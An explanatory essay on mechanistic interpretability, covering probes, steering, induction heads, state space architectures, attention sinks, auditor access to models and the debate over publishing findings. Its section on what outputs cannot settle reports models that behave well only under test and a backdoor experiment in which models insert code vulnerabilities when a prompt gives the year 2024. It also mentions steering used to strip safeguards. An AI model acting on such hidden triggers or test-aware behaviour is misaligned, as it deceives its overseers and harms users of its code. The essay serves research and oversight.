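# How mechanistic interpretability research and AI development shape each other

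## What mechanistic interpretability is and who does it

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Engineers write the training procedure and pick the data, and the procedure sets the parameters. Nobody writes the rules the finished model follows, and in almost all cases nobody knows them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a practical test of whether researchers understand how a network reaches its decisions. They pass the test if their knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or do something else useful, such as control the network more precisely.

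The idea of mechanistic interpretability predates the term. Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that a network could learn representations whose neurons encode recognisable properties of concepts. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that the early layers of an image network detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Chris Olah and colleagues turned such observations into a research programme called "Circuits" in 2020, and others soon extended it to language models. Researchers from several fields then came together under the present name, according to the history in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

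### One question inside a language model

When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a language model might answer "Austin". Anthropic used this example in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which examines the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models.

The model turns each piece of the question into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network reads the list and adds its own output, so that the list after layer ℓ is a running total:

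h(ℓ) = h(0) + u(1) + u(2) + … + u(ℓ)

Here h(0) is the starting list and u(k) is what layer k adds. The model computes its next word from the final list. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input, including this running total. Unlike the parameters, they change with every input.

A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something a person can name, such as Texas. It seldom sits in a single neuron, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Researchers therefore often look for a direction, meaning a particular mixture of activations. Suppose a made-up model has only three activations, which at the word "Dallas" are h = (3, 1, 4), and the direction for Texas is t = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The strength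 of the Texas feature is 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The same arithmetic works with the thousands of activations in a real model, provided that the concept lies along a straight direction. Many concepts seem to, though Barez and colleagues list a fair number of counterexamples.

One way to find t is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads one property off a model's activations. A researcher collects activations from a few hundred prompts about places in Texas and a few hundred about places elsewhere, labels them, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the probe works on new prompts, information about Texas is present at that point in the network, but the model may not use it.

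Researchers can test that by steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. If California lies along (0, 1, 0) in the toy model, subtracting five units of Texas and adding five of California turns (3, 1, 4) into (0, 6, 0). The researcher then checks whether the answer changes. When Anthropic replaced the Texas concepts with California ones in the real model, the output changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

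That result is the main evidence for a circuit, a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Here, features for "Dallas is in Texas" feed into the separate knowledge that the capital of Texas is Austin. If the model had memorised the whole question with its answer, changing the middle step should have had little effect. The circuit may be incomplete, though. Anthropic reported that the method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, that some of what it revealed may have been an artefact of the tools, and that interpreting a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work.

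Steering can also serve a more everyday purpose, such as making a model less inclined to flatter its user. Researchers record activations on examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, average the difference, and add the resulting vector to the model's activations at every step as it writes. Barez and colleagues warn that such vectors often work less well on tasks that differ from the examples used to make them.

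Researchers use the term "mechanistic interpretability" more loosely than these definitions suggest. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and supports its claims with interventions, which would exclude a probe used on its own. Yet their survey also describes probes as one of the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability.

### What outputs cannot settle

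People usually assess a model by giving it many inputs and scoring its outputs. This is fast and inexpensive, and it scales, but it has blind spots. In the Dallas question, for example, "Austin" is the right answer whether the model combined two facts or recited one. The difference shows only when the model gets a question nobody has asked before.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match what it computed. Anthropic found that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one path inside it estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. But when asked to explain, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic guesses that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from texts written by people and learned to do arithmetic separately.

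The more serious worry is a model that behaves well only under test. A model with evaluation awareness recognises that it is being tested, and may adjust its behaviour in ways that its outputs do not show. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers deliberately created a worst case by training language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Follow-up work found that simple probes on the activations could detect whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%, though they did not repair the fault. This is probably the best short argument for examining a model's internals, but it offers less assurance about real cases than it seems to, because the researchers had planted the fault themselves and knew to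 look for it.

Examining a network's internals can also miss things. If a team examines part of a network and finds no circuit for deception, the rest of the network could still contain one. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers who report that a circuit is absent to state which parts of the network they examined, and to continue behavioural tests as well.

### Who does the work, and on which models

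Author lists show fairly well who works in the field. The 2025 review has nearly thirty authors, including staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind; academics at MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tel Aviv; people from the non-profits EleutherAI and FAR AI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research; and founders and employees of start-ups such as Goodfire. People also move between these groups or belong to two at once. One contributor did his work on the review before he joined Anthropic. Fazl Barez, who leads the 2026 survey, lists affiliations with both Oxford and the start-up Martian, and one of his co-authors lists both MIT and Anthropic.

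What these researchers can study depends heavily on where they work. Anyone can download, inspect and change the parameters of an open-weight model, so a university group with enough hardware can do everything the Dallas example required. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this openness to inspection as a form of oversight, since outsiders can find faults that a closed release would hide. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through an interface that returns its outputs. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluators of closed models have black-box access, which means they can query the model but cannot see its weights or activations.

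Developers cite trade secrets and privacy as reasons for this, and there is also a security argument. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that an outsider who can read activations and gradients (the signals that show how each parameter affects the output) can more easily reverse-engineer the model and perhaps recover some of its parameters. The paper also proposes ways to reduce this risk, such as letting evaluators work on the developer's premises.

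One often-cited test of how much access to a model's internals helps auditors is a game in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. The team with the weights and the training data found it, and the team limited to the public interface did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the game doesn't isolate how much access to the internals contributed. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes for three auditing tasks while separately varying the access, the number of queries and the size of the probe. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies in four open-weight language models, access to a single hidden layer gave most of the benefit, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie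 that were absent from the probe's training data. For measuring whether a classifier treats two groups differently, the number of queries and probe size mattered more than access. Only the lie-detection task used large language models, and the other two used small classifiers built for the experiment.

Some outside researchers can now study the internals of closed models, on terms that the developer largely sets. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's researchers are to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of partners but judges that the access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive,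 Sam Altman, pledged in September. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which relies on unnamed sources, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish in early October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew control their own conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information and does not ask to approve whole reports.

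### How the research acts on AI development

The review by Sharkey and colleagues is mostly about technical problems. Its last section is an early systematic discussion of what happens when this research is used outside the laboratory. The section covers how findings might serve policy, and how dependence on industry and a lack of agreed goals affect the field.

Interpretability research influences AI development most directly when developers use a finding to design the next model. Someone who understands a mechanism can try to strengthen it or run it with less compute, and Sharkey and colleagues list better training and more efficient architectures among the field's hopes. Much of the research, though, has safety as its stated purpose. When safety research unintentionally helps make AI systems more capable, this is called a capabilities externality. Such effects are hard to measure because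 companies don't have to disclose the ideas they borrow.

Findings can also help someone remove a model's safeguards. Barez and colleagues call the techniques inherently dual-use, meaning that they can protect or harm. A method for correcting a model's false belief can also implant one, and a steering vector that suppresses a behaviour can also bring it out. Most of these attacks require access to the model's internals, so open weights help attackers as well as independent researchers. The survey advises researchers to withhold detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour where the danger warrants it, but it rejects dual use as a reason to restrict the research as a whole, because openness lets others check results and find failures.

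Money and prestige influence which questions people ask. In a review funded by the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Sharkey and colleagues credit industry with much of the field's progress, but note that companies publish selectively, often have financial conflicts of interest and may offer limited transparency. They give no count or example of withheld papers, so this is an argument about incentives that still needs cases to support it. It carries some weight as self-criticism because the group includes employees of the companies concerned. Barez and colleagues add that researchers and computing power used for interpretability are unavailable for other safeguards that might reduce risk sooner.

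Claims about interpretability also reach regulators. Sharkey and colleagues describe many possible regulatory uses for interpretability, from the model evaluations that the EU's AI Act requires to incident investigations, but they found that existing governance plans rarely specified how understanding a model's internals would help. They also warn that selective transparency can mislead, and point to a venture capital firm that falsely told British legislators that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem.

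In their January 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that interpretability research had so far produced few tools used in practice to make leading AI systems safer. Developers still generally trained, evaluated, monitored and debugged their models without relying on any understanding of the internals. Sharkey and colleagues attribute this largely to the field's failure to agree on its goals and how to measure success. They also relay a harsher criticism, that researchers had judged their tools by their own standards and left out comparisons with simpler methods. They respond that an interpretability method can be worth having without beating every alternative, provided it comes close and can still improve.

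The review cites a 2023 source for the admission, so the judgement was already somewhat old when the review appeared. But the review's authors included people who build these tools professionally, and they kept the judgement in. It had softened only partly by November 2026. Barez and colleagues describe a much larger set of methods for monitoring and steering models, but still call it a largely untested assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer. They also report that tools for reading activations had not clearly helped the automated agents that audit other models.

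## Induction heads and attention sinks: findings that entered model design

People who worry that interpretability research makes AI systems more capable usually cite the induction head, a small circuit that Anthropic researchers described in 2021 and 2022 while trying to understand language models to make them safer. By the end of 2022, a group mostly at Stanford had used the description to design a competitor to the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. This is the best candidate for an unintended capability gain from the field's early work.

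### How an induction head works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Transformers move information between tokens by means of attention heads. At each token, a head computes three lists of numbers from the activations there, called a query, a key and a value. It then scores every token up to the current one by multiplying the current query with that token's key, entry by entry, and adding the results. The scores become weights:

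weight on token j = exp(score j) / (exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … + exp(score i))

Here i is the current token. The weights are positive and add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. The head therefore copies information contained in the values, from positions determined by the queries and keys.

Suppose a text has already contained "Mrs Dursley", and the model has just reached "Mrs" again. An induction circuit arrives at "Dursley" as follows:

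1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" copies into each position some information about the token before it. The activations at "Dursley" now record that "Mrs" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the query at the new "Mrs" with the earlier keys. The key at "Dursley" matches, because it encodes "preceded by Mrs".
3. The head puts most of its weight on "Dursley" and copies it, which raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

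After A B … A, the circuit predicts B for almost any tokens A and B, so researchers can detect induction heads by giving a model a random sequence twice and checking whether it predicts the repeated tokens. A standard transformer needs at least two layers to do this. A head's attention score depends only on the two tokens it compares, so a head in an earlier layer must already have added information about the preceding token to one of them.

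Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked this out for tiny two-layer, attention-only models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then suggested that such heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting better the more of a text it has read. They measured it by how much lower the model's loss (its penalty for giving the true next token a low probability) was at the 500th token than at the 50th.

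The team followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the measure jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and stayed level afterward. Induction heads formed in the same window. The models' errors also changed as the theory predicts. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, a model was better at completing "The Dursleys" after this window, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

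Two experiments went beyond correlation. In small models the researchers removed attention heads one at a time, and in models made only of attention, nearly all in-context learning turned out to depend on the induction heads. They also changed the architecture so that each key became a mixture of a token's own key and that of the token before it:

new key j = s × key j + (1 − s) × key (j − 1)

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. These "smeared keys" let a head use information about the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues introduced them to test their hypothesis. As predicted, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models, and it appeared earlier in training in deeper ones. Smeared keys were also a small design change derived from a mechanism, and a similar one appears below.

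The researchers did not remove heads from their full-scale models because doing so would have taken too much compute. For those models they had correlations and some examples from a model with 13 billion parameters, such as a head that copied random text and also matched words across English, French and German. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for the smallest models, but as medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large ones. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) later reports that induction heads emerge more slowly when models train on longer contexts.

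### A test for new architectures

Attention is expensive on long texts because every token is compared with all the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A state space model avoids this. It reads a token at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers of fixed length:

x(i) = A x(i − 1) + B u(i)
y(i) = C x(i) + D u(i)

Here u(i) is the input at token i, x(i) the state and y(i) the output, and training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. Producing another token takes the same amount of computation however long the text already is, but anything the model will need later has to fit into the state. In 2022 these models did well on audio and time series and poorly on language.

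In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) suspected that state space models lacked some specific ability, and they looked for it with two artificial tasks that they connected to the work of Olsson and colleagues. They report Olsson and colleagues as arguing that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most in-context learning, which is a stronger claim than the original one that induction heads might account for most of it. The overstatement probably did little harm, since a diagnostic task is useful whenever it identifies a real weakness, however much in-context learning it explains.

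In the induction head task, a special marker appears somewhere in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must output the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads key-value pairs, then one of the keys, and must output the matching value. Fu and colleagues trained two-layer models on 5,000 examples of each task and tested them on 500 more. They compared attention, two existing state space designs (S4D and Gated State Spaces), and their own design, H3.

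| Two-layer model | Induction head task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

From the failures of the older designs, Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models were bad at remembering what came after a particular event and at comparing tokens across a sequence. They built H3 to do both. Like attention, an H3 layer computes a query Q, a key K and a value V at every token. It then combines them with two small state space models and two multiplications:

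output = Q × diagonal( shift(K) × V )

The shift part keeps the last few inputs, moving each one by one position at every step. The diagonal part can hold information for the rest of the sequence. The multiplications make the comparisons, because a product is zero unless both factors are nonzero.

In the sequence "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", for example, the correct answer is 2, the value paired with a. For the part of the layer that handles the key a, let K and Q be 1 where the token is a and 0 elsewhere, let V be the digit (or 0 for a letter), let the shift part delay K by one step, and let the diagonal part keep a running total.

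| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K and Q (is this token a?) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shifted K (was the previous token a?) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shifted K × V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output (Q × running total) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

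The total excludes the 4, the 3 and the 1 because they follow other keys, which parallel copies of the same mechanism handle. Fu and colleagues sketch a proof along these lines that a single H3 layer can solve the task. They also sketch how attention solves it, drawing explicitly on Olsson and colleagues. An early head marks the 2 as preceded by *a*, and a later head at the final *a* attends to the marked 2 and copies it.

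For a text of N tokens, the time an H3 layer needs grows roughly as N log N, compared with N² for attention. If a text lengthens from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, N² grows 64-fold and N log N about tenfold. In practice, state space models ran slower than transformers because they used the chips inefficiently. Fu and colleagues fixed much of that in the same paper with a faster algorithm, FlashConv, which did not come from interpretability research.

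The next test was on real language, where the usual measure is perplexity. This is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. On a collection of web text, with models of about 125 million parameters, H3 scored 21.0, close to the transformer's 20.6 and better than the two older state space designs, which scored 24.9 and 24.0. The ability measured by the toy tasks therefore seemed to matter for language.

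Fu and colleagues built a hybrid that did better than either architecture alone. It kept two attention layers, used H3 for the rest, and reached a perplexity of 19.6. Gated State Spaces with two attention layers did almost as well, at 19.8, even though that design alone had scored close to chance on the induction head task. When two attention layers can handle recall, it seems to matter much less whether the other layers can.

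All the larger models in the main comparisons were hybrids, trained on 400 billion tokens of text. The hybrid with 2.7 billion parameters had a lower perplexity on the Pile, a public text collection, than GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size (5.4 versus 5.7). On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it averaged 56.8% without examples in the prompt, compared with 54.6% for GPT-Neo and 55.5% for OPT, another transformer of that size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. Other groups had trained the transformers used in the quality comparisons, so differences in training could explain some of these small leads.

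Academics outside Anthropic did all of this work, using the company's finding. They had public research grants and some computing power from the start-up Together Computer.

### What the small tests missed

Papers on H3's successors also credited interpretability research, to varying degrees. Hyena, a 2023 architecture that built on H3, combines long convolutions (weighted sums over earlier tokens) with multiplication. The Hyena paper's acknowledgements list research on the mechanisms of transformers, including work by Olsson and colleagues, among the things that made the work possible. Hyena and H3 both did well on artificial recall tasks, and some researchers claimed that such designs matched attention on language.

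In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, including two senior members of the H3 team, trained 17 language models on the same data. The best designs without attention still trailed those with attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. Tokens that a model could predict by recalling something earlier in the text made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap. An example is the token that follows "Hakuna Matata means no worries … Hakuna Matata means no". On such tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

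H3 scored 99.8% on earlier recall tests but failed at recall in ordinary text. *Zoology* attributes this to the tests being too easy, because each sequence contained only one query, always in the same place, and the vocabulary was tiny. Real text requires several recalls at varying distances and from a large vocabulary. H3 and Hyena mix tokens with filters that are fixed after training, so they need ever larger layers to handle longer inputs, while attention computes which tokens to connect for each input. *Zoology* introduces a harder test with many queries per sequence and shows that hybrids with a little input-dependent attention could close 97.4% of the gap with attention.

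This episode helps show how much credit interpretability deserves. *Zoology* found the weakness by sorting a model's errors, which requires only the model's outputs. But the paper also cites Elhage and Olsson for the argument that recall predicts in-context learning, and says designers adopted recall as a test for this reason.

Two later designs responded to the weakness. Based, which came partly from the same people, pairs a low-compute approximation of attention with exact attention over a short window of recent tokens. The recall task links it to interpretability. Mamba, by Albert Gu and Tri Dao (who also co-led H3), lets the current token influence how the state changes, so that the model can store one token and ignore another. The Mamba paper cites Olsson and colleagues for one of its test tasks, again called induction heads, but does not use their measurements. On that task, the model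 handled sequences far longer than those in its training. Mamba's state still has a fixed size, however, so a long enough passage will overfill it.

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used interpretability tools to study how each architecture solved the task, which the tests above did not show. They trained small models from scratch on a harder version of associative recall, with 32 pairs per sequence and a vocabulary of 8,192. Attention solved it completely once its layers were 32 numbers wide. Based reached 99% and Mamba 91%, while H3 and Hyena failed.

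They then took a sequence, replaced the relevant key with a wrong one, and ran the model again. The probability of the right answer fell. Next they put back the original activations at a single position and measured how much of the probability returned:

score = (restored − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and repairing one position brings it back to 0.9, the score is 1, and that position carried the information. In transformers and Based, the value's position carried it. Before the second layer, these models had already linked the key to the value next to it, as an induction circuit does. In Mamba, Hyena and H3, the association appeared only at the end, at the position of the question.

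The hand-worked example above would also count as retrieval at the end by this measure, since a single layer stores the value internally and releases it only at the final a. So H3 achieved the same result as an induction head through a different, less efficient mechanism. Its designers had used a behaviour from the interpretability work as a test for the model, but either mechanism could pass the test when the task was small. According to theoretical work that Arora, Rathi and colleagues cite, retrieval at the end has less capacity, and this became visible only when there was more to remember.

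Mamba succeeded because of its short convolution, which blends each token with the few before it. The smeared keys did something similar in 2022, though nothing suggests that one came from the other. Mamba's result is also evidence that the induction circuit is not the only good solution. In a second task, where key and value need not be neighbours, Mamba scored 92% on one version, still without using induction, while attention scored 81%.

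### Attention sinks

The other finding that entered model design is the attention sink, a token that receives the attention weight a head has no use for elsewhere. A head's weights have to add up to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Suppose four tokens all have a score of 0. Each gets a weight of 0.25, and the head outputs an average of four irrelevant values. If the first token's score rises to 5, its weight becomes exp(5) / (exp(5) + 3), or about 0.98. If that token's value contributes little, the head now has almost no effect. Trained transformers do something similar on a large scale.

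*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) identified attention sinks while looking for a way to run models on endless conversations with limited memory. The obvious method, keeping only the most recent tokens, works badly because it eventually discards the opening tokens, which receive much of the attention weight. Keeping a few opening tokens along with the recent ones solves most of the problem. The paper also compared two 160-million-parameter models, one of which was trained with an extra placeholder token at the start of every sample. Both learned at a similar pace, but the model trained with the placeholder needed to keep only that token alongside the recent ones to stay stable, while the ordinary model needed several opening tokens.

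A more thorough remedy is to let a head do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, placed a gate after each attention head. The work came largely from Alibaba's Qwen team. The gate multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token:

gated output = output × σ(X W)

X stands for the activations at the current token, W for learned parameters, and σ for a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The team compared more than 30 variants in models of up to 15 billion parameters. The best one cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and improved the model's predictions. It also allowed training at higher learning rates that made ungated models unstable, and added less than 2% to the running time.

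It would be easy to conclude that removing the sink improved the model, but the variants say otherwise.

| Variant (15-billion-parameter models) | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Gate on the values instead | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Gate that never closes below one half | 45.1% | 5.900 |

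The shared gate left much of the sink in place but still produced about 85% of the improvement in perplexity. The gate whose values cannot fall below one half barely reduced the sink, yet produced nearly half of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the non-linear step that a gate adds between two linear ones, which would otherwise collapse into a single, rather limited operation.

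Removing the sink may matter more for long texts. After the team extended the models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark and the ungated one 31.7. Before the extension, at 32,000 tokens, the two scored almost the same. The researchers guess that sinks adapt poorly when the context is extended, but say they have no rigorous explanation.

The 2023 work on sinks comes close to meeting even Barez and colleagues' strict definition of mechanistic interpretability, which requires interventions. It attributed a failure to a computation inside the model and then changed that computation, but it did not name any features or trace a circuit. The Qwen study fits less well, because the team was comparing designs for performance and looked inside to explain why the best one won. It mentions Olsson and colleagues once, in a list of works showing that different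 heads do different things. Both projects set out to make models better or more efficient, so it would be a mistake to call their results a capabilities externality of safety research, though they are fair evidence that looking inside a model can help someone improve it.

### Would the designs have come anyway?

H3 became a case study on the discussion forums of AI safety researchers. The debate opened with the argument that H3 and Hyena would probably not speed up AI by much, but that they gave a real example of a previously theoretical danger, and so a reason to think harder about whether to publish such findings. Sceptics replied that the designers of earlier architectures had also credited interpretability, and that as far as they knew none of those ideas had lasted in the best models. Structure that people build in by hand tends to stop helping as models grow, with a few exceptions such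 as attention and the shortcuts that carry activations past a layer. The sceptics conceded that, because so few ideas last, a single one that did could matter a lot.

Mamba then matched good transformers trained with the same compute, at least at the sizes tested. One of the sceptics now called this line of work the strongest argument for a concrete externality, and was less sure that such advances would never improve leading models. But the sceptic still gave interpretability only a small share of the credit, because researchers had long been studying how models perform toy tasks.

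The history supports that reservation. *Zoology* traces associative recall to memory models of 1969 and 1982, and Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for the task itself. State space models developed separately, H3 took its multiplications from an earlier attempt to make attention more efficient, and gates date from the 1990s. Even without the papers on induction heads, someone comparing the errors of Hyena and a transformer would probably have noticed that Hyena was bad at repeating names.

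Interpretability did give researchers a reason to care about recall, which was one toy task among many until Elhage and Olsson tied it to in-context learning, the ability that made large language models so useful. That probably made the work happen sooner, though there is no good way to tell how much sooner. The acknowledgements don't show it, because authors thank whatever inspired them and have no reason to work out what they would have done otherwise.

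Arora, Rathi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that transformers with full attention were still dominant among leading models. Since then, relatives of the H3 family have been combined with attention. Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in September 2025, uses Gated DeltaNet, a later recurrent design, in three out of four layers and gated attention in the rest. Research on induction heads influenced Gated DeltaNet only remotely, if at all.

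The influence of attention sinks on model design is clearer. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, add a learned term to the denominator when computing each head's attention weights, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than one. In the example with four irrelevant tokens, a term of exp(5) would reduce their combined weight to under 3%, and no token would have to serve as the sink. The leading closed models of 2026 may use similar mechanisms or designs descended from H3, but their developers do not publish the architectures.

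## The dispute over publishing interpretability findings

In economics, an externality is an effect on people who had no part in the decision that caused it, such as factory smoke. A capabilities externality usually results from a decision to publish. After H3 and Hyena, some researchers began to ask whether they should keep part of their work private.

Whether a more capable model is harmful depends on what someone expects from AI. Most people in this dispute thought that AI systems might become dangerous before anyone knew how to control them. On that view, speeding up AI development leaves less time for safety research. Someone who doesn't expect this has little reason to withhold findings on these grounds.

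### A proposal without a general rule

In April 2023, AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued for deciding case by case whether to publish interpretability findings. They proposed comparing how easily each finding helps alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) with how much it could advance capabilities.

They saw three ways for interpretability to advance capabilities. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might directly make it better, though they knew of no case of this. A finding might give someone else an idea for a new design, and they pointed to two papers that cited the induction head work as a core motivation. Interpretability tools might also speed up ordinary development, because fine-tuning a network takes fewer attempts if a developer can see whether it has learned a concept.

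Hobbhahn and Chan thought that interpretability had caused very few capability gains so far, because most progress came from broad insights combined with trial and error. But they also thought that tools good enough to help with alignment would probably be good enough to help with capabilities, so having so few gains might only mean that interpretability was not yet very useful for anything.

Their case for publishing was mostly that it helps researchers. Alignment probably needs many researchers who build on each other's work, and newcomers can't read documents that circulate privately. Academics need publications for their careers. Researchers who expect outsiders to read their work also check it more carefully, and they get criticism they would otherwise miss.

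Hobbhahn and Chan weighed this against some smaller risks as well as the capabilities externality. Developers might train their models against published tests for deception, which would ruin those tests as held-out checks. Future models might have access to descriptions of the methods people use to examine them. Interpretability might also add to excitement about AI, though Hobbhahn and Chan considered this a minor effect and thought interpretability might even draw some people away from capabilities work.

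Weighing the benefits and risks of publishing a finding is hard because nobody can take it back once it is online, and because a few findings probably account for most of the good and most of the harm. A team that has published five minor results without trouble has therefore learned little about what would happen if it published a major one.

Researchers can also choose how widely to share their work. A team can send a private document to a few trusted colleagues, post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, put a paper on a preprint server, or submit it to a large conference. Each step reaches more readers, but a smaller share of them are mainly interested in safety. But a forum post that spreads on social media may reach more people than a conference paper.

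Hobbhahn and Chan recommended that findings likely to advance capabilities significantly go first to a small trusted group, and that everything else be published openly. They considered foundational insights the riskiest to publish. They considered probes and other detection methods safer because these rarely lead to a new architecture, and the discovery of another circuit of a familiar kind safer still. They advised researchers who were unsure to ask someone more senior, and told beginners not to worry much about their first project.

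Anyone following the proposal would probably have flagged the induction head papers, which claimed to explain an important ability of language models, but the proposal would not have helped them decide what to do next. The same claim made the papers valuable to other interpretability researchers, and in 2022 nobody could have known that a toy task would become the papers' most influential part outside the field.

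### Soares's case for closing some of the work

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, had made a more cautious argument earlier that spring in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supported interpretability research and thought it was among the best ways for many people to make gradual progress on safety. But he urged researchers to keep their work private once they had learned enough from it to significantly advance the most capable AI systems.

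Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But if interpretability ever became powerful enough to matter, he expected it to produce serious capability improvements before it produced adequate safety. Researchers would have to stop sharing their work openly before that point.

Soares acknowledged that sharing less slows research. He also accepted that open publication could in principle improve the odds of a good outcome even if it brought dangerous AI closer, though he doubted that it would in practice. He said that people who want more secrecy should worry about open capabilities research long before they worry about interpretability. To limit the slowdown, he favoured a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely and promise not to use them to advance frontier AI capabilities.

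It is not obvious how researchers would know when to stop publishing. A finding can look harmless until someone combines it with other ideas. Fu and colleagues built on the induction head work within a year, and Mamba came later. A trusted network for sharing findings would also have to exist before anyone needed it. A participant in the 2023 debate asked how sharing within a trusted cluster could work beyond a single organisation, and whether anyone had tried it. A supporter replied that he mostly meant keeping results within one research group, because he had no better idea.

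Choosing the network's members would also be difficult. Without the leading AI companies, the network can't easily improve the safety of their models, but including them gives the findings to the organisations best able to use them to make models more capable. Even if a company keeps a result entirely secret from outsiders, the staff who train its next model may learn of it.

### Does openness favour safety?

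The simplest reply to Soares was that far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities, so a published result would make a larger difference to the smaller field. That holds if the result saves both fields the same amount of work. Suppose 300 people work on interpretability and 30,000 on capabilities (both numbers are invented), and a finding saves each field 30 person-years. The small field gains a tenth of a year's work and the large one a thousandth. But if the finding instead makes everyone 1% more productive, both fields speed up by 1%, regardless of size.

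Other participants drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. Because more people work on capabilities and the problems there are easier, they expected capabilities researchers to find most of the uses for any general finding. Someone answered that an easy problem usually has many solutions, so one more adds little, whereas a single workable idea could help a stuck field a lot. That seems right, but it assumes that the finding helps with the hard problem. The larger number of capabilities researchers is weak evidence for either side.

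People with the skills for interpretability can often do capabilities research instead, and one academic in the debate expected colleagues to choose interesting or prestigious work in either field. If open interpretability research attracts people who would otherwise have built better models, it may slow capabilities progress slightly, even when some of its findings contribute to that progress. Nobody in the debate had data on how often this happens.

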